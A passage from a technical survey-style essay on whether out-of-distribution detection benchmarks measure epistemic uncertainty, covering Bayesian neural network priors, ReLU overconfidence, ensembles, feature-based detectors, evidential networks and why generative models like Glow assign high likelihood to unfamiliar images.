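Real networks are far more flexible than a learner with two hypotheses, so under a vague prior, plenty of disagreement plausibly survives on unfamiliar inputs. But a vague prior is often not the best one for the task. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with a squared exponential kernel and the other with a periodic kernel, which encodes that the function repeats. The periodic kernel halved the squared error on held-out points, from 0.029 to 0.014, and gave the training data a higher probability. It also stayed confident outside the range of the data, where the squared exponential posterior became uncertain. That confidence was justified because sine waves repeat, but it made the periodic model worse at detecting OOD inputs.

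It is harder to say whether a good posterior should be uncertain about house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, since none of the network's ten classes is correct. D'Angelo and Henning point out that disagreement on such inputs may remain even after infinite data from the training distribution, and they doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for it. Further data could reduce this uncertainty only if someone decided what label a house number should get.

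### Why ReLU classifiers grow confident far from their data

Exact posteriors can thus be confident about unfamiliar inputs for good reasons, but ReLU classifiers are also confident about them for a reason unrelated to knowledge. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a single trained network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the origin in almost any direction.

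A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the score of every class is a linear function of the input. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave a region and later return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. The score of class $k$ there is

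$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The gap between the top class and any other class then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax function turns a growing gap into a probability approaching 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, for instance, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 20$. The proof requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, which normal training is very unlikely to produce.

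Images have bounded pixel values, so $\alpha x$ soon stops being an image and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise. On a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. They then moved the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, and the network still assigned confidence above 95% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

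Averaging over weights can limit confidence far from the data. Suppose the gap between two classes is $w\alpha$, and the posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so about 84% of it lies above zero. Far from the data, positive values of $w$ give the first class a probability near 1 and negative values give a probability near 0, so the average levels off at about 84% instead of climbing to 100%.

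Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general version of this for two-class networks. It is enough to put a Gaussian on the weights of the last layer. If the Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $\phi$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the input, a standard approximation gives

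$$\text{confidence} \approx s\!\left(\frac{|\mu^{\top}\phi|}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}\right)$$

where $s$ is the logistic function. Far from the data, both the numerator and the square root grow in proportion to the features, so their ratio approaches a limit and the confidence stays below 1.

How far below 1 the confidence stays depends on $\Sigma$, and therefore on the width of the prior. Kristiadi and colleagues chose that width partly by favouring low confidence on noise images, so the good results on noise are partly due to tuning. The AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995 for two CIFAR-10 classes against noise scaled up a hundredfold, but only from 0.958 to 0.964 for the usual benchmark of all ten classes against SVHN. The repair matters most for inputs much further from the training data than SVHN's house numbers. It also failed in one of their experiments. On the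 ten MNIST digits, the last-layer method still gave noise scaled by 2,000 an average confidence of 99.9%, while an approximation covering all the layers brought this down to 55.6%.

Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout average over a handful of networks instead of a full Gaussian. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied how the uncertainty scores from these methods behave as one input feature grows without limit. They proved that, under a mild condition on the slopes, four common measures (the top class probability, the variance across models, the predictive entropy and the mutual information) all approach fixed values. This happens because the measures are computed from the networks' predictions, which themselves approach fixed values.

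The fixed value can be high or low. If five networks each end up fully confident in one of two classes, the mutual information is zero when they all predict the same class and 0.97 bits when they split three to two. Far from the data, it depends on whether the networks happen to extrapolate towards different classes, and moving the input twice as far away does not change it.

Ulmer and Cinà infer that these methods cannot detect OOD inputs reliably. The theorem alone doesn't show this, because a fixed uncertainty value would still separate OOD inputs from the training data if it were higher than the values on the training data. In their plots for a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, mutual information was lowest around the training data. But the theorem does show that uncertainty won't keep rising as inputs become less familiar.

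### The closest approximation to a real posterior

The low-compute approximations might still cause much of the trouble on real images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by approximating the posterior of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as they could. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. If the simulation runs long enough, the particle visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Collecting 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, run on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Separate runs agreed well on most predictions but not on all the individual weights, so even this is an approximation.

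On ordinary test images, the averaged prediction was more accurate than that of a deep ensemble of 50 networks. Its OOD detection was less impressive:

| OOD dataset | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, which measures distances between features, are specialised detectors that don't try to approximate a posterior. Yet ranking posterior approximations by the SVHN column would put both above the most faithful approximation available. The comparison with the ensemble is more favourable to the benchmark, since the most faithful approximation scored higher than the ensemble. However, the score was the top class probability of the averaged prediction, so these results don't test mutual information.

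More surprisingly, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the least accurate of the methods compared when images were corrupted, and at high levels of corruption it was less accurate than a single ordinary network. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network, even though it was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced this to weights that the training data do not constrain. MNIST digits have a black border, so some pixels are zero in every training image. The network multiplies such a pixel by a weight $w$, and the product is zero whatever $w$ is. The probability of the training labels is therefore the same for every value of $w$, and the posterior for $w$ is identical to its prior. If a test image has noise in the border,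 these random weights affect the network's output. With 100 border pixels at full brightness and independent weights of standard deviation $\tau$, each unit in the first layer receives an extra input with standard deviation $10\tau$.

An ordinary network avoids this problem because weight decay pushes unused weights to zero, so the border pixels don't affect its output. A deep ensemble avoids it too, because it averages several such networks. Real datasets seldom have pixels that are always black, but Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training set. They extended the proof to convolutional networks, where the constant sum has to hold within small patches of the image. As predicted, adding noise to MNIST images along directions that hardly vary in the training data made the Bayesian prediction much worse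 but barely affected the single network.

By the definition of epistemic uncertainty, the posterior was right to be uncertain about these weights. The training set contains no information about whether a bright border matters, and more varied images would supply it. The problem is the prior, which treats a border pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. The single network predicts better because it happens to treat whatever never varied in training as irrelevant, which is a better assumption.

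Izmailov and colleagues built that guess into a new prior, which gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training images barely vary. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. The same prior should make OOD detection worse when only the border of an image looks unusual, because networks that ignore the border will disagree less about that image.

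### Priors that revert to ignorance

A defender of Bayesian uncertainty can accept all this and answer that we should choose better priors. If a squared exponential kernel becomes uncertain away from the data, we could give a neural network a prior with the same property. But people can't see what a prior on millions of weights implies about functions. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) describes choosing such a prior by hand as "fiendishly difficult" and proposes learning one from related tasks instead. The more common approach is a *function-space prior*, in which the modeller states beliefs about the function itself, usually as a Gaussian process, and then fits the network to them.

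Placing a prior directly on functions is difficult for variational methods, which search a family of simple distributions for the best match to the posterior and need to measure how far each candidate is from the prior. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a problem in earlier work, where the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite between the distribution over a finite network's functions and a typical Gaussian process. One workaround takes the prior from a network of the same design and approximates both networks as linear in their weights.

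*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin and Pförtner, 2024) adapts the Laplace approximation so that a Gaussian process prior can express smoothness or periodicity, and the method remained competitive on standard prediction tasks. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) instead makes the network's activation functions trainable, and shows that even one wide hidden layer can then reproduce a chosen prior over functions.

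These methods show that modellers can choose the prior, but not that the prior must favour uncertainty away from the data. The software library *laplax* (2025) demonstrates FSP-Laplace with a periodic prior because that prior improves the predictions. D'Angelo and Henning found in their sine-wave experiment that a prior of this kind led to confident predictions outside the data. They also point out that, in practice, the function-space methods available in 2021 match the desired prior only on a set of inputs that the modeller specifies beforehand. To get high uncertainty on unfamiliar images, the modeller would have to cover them in that set, which is close to training on OOD data.

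Two papers from October 2026 place the prior on the distribution that generates the data, rather than on functions. In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), each plausible distribution implies its own best-fitting network, and the spread of these networks is the epistemic uncertainty. The paper argues that this keeps uncertainty high wherever no data have appeared. But the prior includes a base distribution that describes what examples might look like before any are observed, so the modeller's assumptions about empty regions now enter through that distribution. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) argues that priors on weights cannot distinguish regions full of data from empty ones. This is too strong as a general claim, since the cosine networks of D'Angelo and Henning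 had ordinary Gaussian priors on their weights and could distinguish such regions for two-dimensional inputs.

Priors should matter most when data are scarce, and there is some evidence that Bayesian methods improve detection in that case. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding scores from single networks. But *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* had found AUROCs below 0.5 for large Bayesian networks trained on little data, so a small training set doesn't guarantee either result.

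*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) shows most clearly the effect of changing only the prior. In its experiment, networks were fitted to clusters of points on a line. With random ReLU networks as the prior, the model became confident in the gaps between clusters, where its predictions were wrong. The sampled prior functions were almost straight lines, so fitting them at the clusters also determined their values in between. Replacing them with wavier random functions, similar to draws from a Gaussian process, kept the uncertainty high in the gaps. However, the paper's correlations between uncertainty and actual error show that when a model was better at identifying unfamiliar regions, its uncertainty did not necessarily rank its errors more accurately.

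## Can a detector succeed without measuring what the model does not know?

Suppose every image in one dataset is brighter than every image in another. A rule that scores images by their average brightness separates the two datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, without running the classifier. The scores would be the same whether the classifier was trained on fifty images or fifty thousand, so they can't measure its epistemic uncertainty. A high AUROC is good evidence that a score measures epistemic uncertainty only if a score that doesn't measure it would be unlikely to separate the datasets as well.

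Real benchmarks can be almost this easy. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel, then scored test images by how probable their pixel values were. Average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds) was above 99% on three common OOD sets of resized photographs. It was only 58% on crops of scenes from the LSUN dataset, but a rule that measured only edge strength reached about 87.5% there. Ahmed and Courville then held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, so that the unfamiliar images came from the same source as the familiar ones. The pixel rule's average precision fell to 11%, where random scores would get about 10%.

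They didn't test SVHN, but brightness can greatly affect detection there too. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one detector built from density models of CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.995 on SVHN house numbers dimmed to a fifth of their brightness, and 0.312 on the same images brightened by 80%.

### What the ideal detector computes

If we knew the density of in-distribution inputs, $p_{\text{in}}$, and of OOD inputs, $p_{\text{out}}$, the best possible score would be their ratio:

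$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Paplhám and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the optimal score for OOD detection is the ratio of an input's density under the OOD distribution to its density under the in-distribution data. At any false-alarm rate, no other score catches more OOD inputs, so none has a higher AUROC. Neither density depends on the labels.

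In an example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and the same variance. The ratio of OOD to in-distribution density is $e^{2x-2}$, which rises with $x$, so the best detector uses $x$ as its score. Its AUROC is about 0.92. If the OOD mean moves to $-2$, the best score becomes $-x$, and using $x$ gives an AUROC of only 0.08.

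Suppose these inputs have labels, and a classifier has learned the exact label probabilities for every $x$. It has no epistemic uncertainty, so a perfect epistemic estimate is constant and has an AUROC of 0.5, while the detector that uses $x$ as its score still gets 0.92.

### Detectors with no epistemic claim

Many detectors use the classifier but make no attempt to estimate what it has failed to learn. Some use its *logits*, the scores $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$ that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The maximum logit detector reports the largest one, and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. The energy score combines all of them:

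$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. A higher energy suggests an OOD input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares a familiar image with one from SVHN. The softmax confidence was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second, but the energies were $-11.19$ and $-7.11$.

The energy differs more because the softmax function discards the overall level of the logits. With $T = 1$, the logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, so a shift in all the logits cancels out:

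| Logits for two classes | Top probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 0.998 | 10 | −10.00 |
| (5, −1) | 0.998 | 5 | −5.00 |

Two networks could therefore make identical predictions on every input and still have different energy scores. Mutual information and regret depend only on the predicted probabilities, so they would be the same for both. The level of the logits may help detect unfamiliar images, but it doesn't measure uncertainty about the label.

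Other detectors work one layer earlier, on the list of features $e(x)$ from which the network computes its logits. The Mahalanobis method finds the mean $\mu_c$ of each class's training features and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest mean:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance determines how much a displacement in each direction adds to the distance. If the features vary independently, a displacement of 2 in a feature with variance 4 adds 1 to the distance, while the same displacement in a feature with variance 0.01 adds 400. Nearest-neighbour detectors don't use the Gaussian assumption and instead measure the distance to the closest training images in feature space.

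*Outlier exposure* changes the training instead. Developers collect sample outliers $x'$ and add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The network learns to spread its probabilities on outliers because doing so lowers the loss, without any comparison between plausible models.

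These methods can beat Bayesian ones by a wide margin, as the Mahalanobis method did on SVHN in tests by Izmailov and colleagues. But no detector is best in every setting. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and more have appeared since. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) write in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the leading methods for already trained networks now edit the activations of intermediate layers, and that their performance varies across datasets and models. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that differed only in how they were trained. Many detectors worked well with the standard training recipe but got worse with others.

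### Familiar features and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier do not measure whether an image came from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether the image produces unusual features, and softmax probabilities measure the network's confidence about which known label to assign.

To show how features fail, they trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely because training had not rewarded the network for telling them apart.

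Li and colleagues then looked for the limit of what any feature-based detector could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on features from both the familiar and the OOD images, whereas an ordinary detector is never trained on the OOD images. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might do better. But no score computed from the features can distinguish two images whose features are identical.

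A second source of error, feature directions that don't help separate the OOD data, is easier to fix in principle. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a particular OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with images of classes absent from ImageNet made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals. We would expect this from the density ratio, since the best score depends on the OOD set, which developers usually don't know in advance.

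Softmax probabilities can indicate uncertainty about familiar images and confidence about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably split its probability between labels even though the image is familiar. Li and colleagues found that scores based on these probabilities separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet images. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, a threshold on the top probability that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

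One of Li and colleagues' examples is less convincing as a criticism of uncertainty estimates. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from image captions. At the 95% threshold, it accepted about 95% of these pairs, so detection was no better than chance. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the model's training data. If the model's answers on SNLI are mostly right, it should be confident, and the uncertainty estimate is working even though it fails to detect the new dataset.

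The usual repairs didn't remove these problems:

- **Larger networks.** The largest one tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still left more than 5% of error from features that the linear classifier couldn't separate.
- **An extra class for unfamiliar objects.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
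- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes, but accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. The network became a better detector and a worse classifier.

Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior collapses to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet OOD inputs still exist. A perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would then be useless for detecting them. They illustrated this with a Laplace approximation for the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection performance fell towards that of a single network.

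The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine every weight. This is plausible for one linear layer on fixed features, but not in general. The weights on MNIST's always-black border pixels keep their prior no matter how many digits the network is trained on. A weaker version still holds, because familiar data do determine the answer for some unfamiliar inputs, as they do for the learner that has worked out addition. A drop in AUROC as the training set grows can therefore mean that the estimate is working correctly.

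Some researchers have changed their evaluations in response. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites Li and colleagues and does not use OOD detection as evidence about epistemic uncertainty, relying instead on how well the estimate ranks prediction errors. It reports OOD results only for readers interested in detection itself.

### Feature collapse

The overlap between dogs and cats is a case of feature collapse, which DUQ's training penalty is meant to discourage. In a minimal example, the inputs are pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and the label depends only on $x_1$. A network can reach perfect accuracy with the single feature $e(x) = x_1$. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$ then have identical features, logits and energies, even if the training data never contained an $x_2$ above 1. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that test accuracy doesn't reveal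 collapse, because networks with and without it can be equally accurate.

The standard remedy is SNGP's cap on residual layers, which have the form $f(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $c$ below 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

Different inputs then have different features, but this guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.9$, each layer preserves at least a tenth of the distance between two inputs, so ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only one ten-billionth of it.

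In practice, even this guarantee is usually missing. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), most networks of this kind allow $c$ to exceed 1 because that works better, but the lower bound is then negative, which any network satisfies. Networks also reduce the resolution of an image as they process it, which gives images that differ only in fine detail the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) also found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the features, could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that SNGP had not capped it.

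*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the remedy reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections, while training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still described collapse as an obstacle.

However, preventing collapse also preserves differences unrelated to the label, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. A network's AUROC may then rise because the network has become sensitive to these differences, as the brightness rule is.

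### Does ensemble disagreement add anything?

Deep ensembles look like a safer case, because disagreement between networks is supposed to be epistemic by construction. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement contributes anything of its own on shifted data. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, which splits much as entropy does:

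$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{variance across networks}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } U(p_m)}_{\text{single-network uncertainty}}$$

For two networks that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total of 0.5 consists of 0.32 from disagreement and 0.18 from the average.

Abe and colleagues trained ten five-network ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the networks disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same single-network uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared.

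Bayes' rule shows why this matters for detection. Write $u$ for the average single-network uncertainty of an image and $v$ for the variance across the networks:

$$\frac{P(\text{out}\mid u,v)}{P(\text{in}\mid u,v)} = \frac{p(v\mid u,\text{out})}{p(v\mid u,\text{in})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{out}\mid u)}{P(\text{in}\mid u)}$$

If $v$ has the same distribution on both kinds of image once $u$ is known, the first factor on the right is 1, and the disagreement adds no further information about where the image came from. The disagreement alone could still give a good AUROC, but only because it rises and falls with a quantity that the field usually interprets as aleatoric.

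The variance among the networks' predictions equals the amount by which averaging them lowers the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities. Abe and colleagues compared this gain, image by image, with the gain from replacing a small network with a single wider network that performed as well as the ensemble. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. High variance therefore identifies images on which a larger network would do better. The error on these images is arguably reducible, though a larger network reduces it without any new data.

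All the shifted datasets in this study had the same classes as the training set, so it doesn't show how ensembles respond to new classes such as house numbers. Its results are also compatible with Hofman and colleagues' finding that ensembles beat a single network on textures and on plants and animals. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble is better than one of its members, but claim that a larger single network can match it. They also found that, in a simple example, exact Bayesian inference did give a higher variance on OOD inputs after the same adjustment. From this they infer that the networks in an ensemble shouldn't be treated as samples from the true posterior.

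### Detection without shrinking uncertainty

Evidential networks show that a score can detect OOD inputs while lacking the defining property of epistemic uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a wide class of these networks learns from in-distribution data. If training succeeds completely, the Dirichlet distribution for an input $x$ has the parameters

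$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\eta(x)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the prior, usually 1 for each class, $\eta(x)$ is the list of true label probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a regularisation weight that the developer chooses. The number of training examples doesn't appear.

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the parameters sum to $10 + 100 = 110$, so the uncertainty $K/S$ is 10/110, or about 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is 10/20, or 0.5. Training on a million more examples would bring the network's uncertainty closer to these values but would not lower the values themselves. The loss that Sensoy and colleagues used has a different target, which has no simple formula but is also fixed.

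Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real images. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose while the networks' mutual information stayed almost constant, so anyone using mutual information to decide whether to collect more data would make the same decision at every training set size.

Yet the networks could detect OOD images, which Shen and colleagues explain by comparing them with energy-based detectors. The negative logarithm of $S$ has the same form as the energy score, and training makes $S$ large on familiar images. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with four OOD sets, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001 improved the average AUROC. By the formula above, this change would also lower the estimated uncertainty on familiar images from 0.5 to 0.001 with no new training data.

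The theorem only determines the output where there are training data, so it doesn't explain why $S$ should be smaller on unfamiliar images when training included none. The poor detection results for evidential networks in the ImageNet tests of Hofman and colleagues suggest that $S$ isn't reliably smaller on such images.

Shen and colleagues also found a remedy whose results support the benchmark. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should, and the detection AUROC also rose, especially on CIFAR-100. But retraining with more data had exposed the original fault, while the AUROC had looked acceptable.

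### If the alarm works, does its source matter?

A practitioner can reply that a detector is useful whatever produces its scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes the shared goal of these methods as a score and a threshold that prevent reliance on predictions for OOD inputs. A hospital that wants to catch scans from an unfamiliar type of machine should use the Mahalanobis method if it catches more of them than mutual information does. Shen and colleagues likewise consider evidential networks usable as efficient detectors.

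This reply is right about detection, provided that the inputs in use resemble the ones in the test. Li and colleagues add that an alarm is often the wrong goal, since the hospital might prefer a classifier that labels the new machine's scans correctly. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that the benchmark validates estimates of epistemic uncertainty. If only the alarm matters, then mutual information, energy and average brightness are all judged by how well they detect unusual inputs, and detecting them best doesn't make any of the three an estimate of what the model doesn't know. A developer deciding which images to label needs to know which ones the model could learn from, and a high AUROC doesn't show that a score identifies them.

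Comparing only scores that are epistemic by design would exclude brightness rules, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because the ensemble variance that Abe and colleagues examined and the evidential mutual information that Shen and colleagues examined are both supposed to be epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* makes such a comparison on CIFAR-10, where mutual information separated OOD images better than two other epistemic measures, though the paper cautions that this can depend on the shift. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images with repeated human labels. They ranked the methods by how well each detected plainly different OOD images, and again by how well each identified the model's regret. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 when they measured regret with the logarithmic loss. With two other losses, the correlations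 ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, so the benchmark can be informative, but it is a weak guide to which estimate is best.

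## Why do generative models assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images?

The ideal detector needs the densities of both training and OOD images, but developers rarely know the density of OOD images. They can estimate the density of training images with a generative model, which needs no labels. If OOD images were spread uniformly over all possible images, the ideal detector would flag images with low density under the training distribution. This looked safer than relying on a classifier's confidence, because a density must integrate to 1, so training that raises it on familiar images has to lower it somewhere else.

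*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested an idea that goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, that generative models assign low likelihood to unfamiliar inputs. The idea failed on the standard benchmark, where models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself.

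### The size of the failure

The study covered three types of model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder generates each image from a hidden code, and researchers can only approximate its likelihood. Glow is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, which training pushes towards a standard Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is exact:

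$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images from the same dataset | OOD images |
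|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |

The gap of 1.075 bits between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, after training on CelebA. After training on ImageNet, it assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar dataset in both pairs in the table.

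A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but the reverse did not happen when the model was trained on SVHN. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training on CIFAR-10, so stopping early wouldn't have helped, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models changed almost nothing. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under a CIFAR-10 model. Yet samples from that model never looked like the house numbers in SVHN.

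### Lower variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the direction of the effect with a second-order approximation. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the OOD distribution, and suppose both have the same mean $x_0$, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Approximate the model's log-likelihood by a parabola around $x_0$. The constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

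$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the log-likelihood curves downwards around the mean, its second derivatives are negative. If the OOD images also vary less than the training images, the difference in covariance is negative too, and the product is positive.

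To calculate the curvature, they built a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image. This version still preferred SVHN. With the measured variances of the three colour channels, the predicted gap is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian for $z$ and the $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights. Since squares cannot be negative, no setting of the weights reverses the sign. The argument also predicts that moving pixels towards grey, which shrinks their variance, should raise the likelihood, and it did.

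The parabola is accurate only near the mean, and the formula applies only to the modified Glow. In the ordinary version, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN, but the volume term made the total higher.

The same effect occurs in a model with no neural network. Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and the training data follow it. Apart from a constant, each coordinate $x_i$ contributes $-x_i^2/2$ to the log-density. For the training data, the average of $x_i^2$ is 1, so the average contribution is $-0.5$. For OOD data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25, it is $-0.125$. The OOD data therefore score 0.375 nats (natural-log units) higher per dimension, or 1,152 nats in all, and a detector that flags low density has an AUROC of almost 0.

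If we swap the datasets, the failure disappears. The log-likelihood under a model with variance 0.25 includes a term $-2x_i^2$ for each coordinate, which averages $-0.5$ on the model's own data and $-2$ on data with variance 1.

### Typical sets

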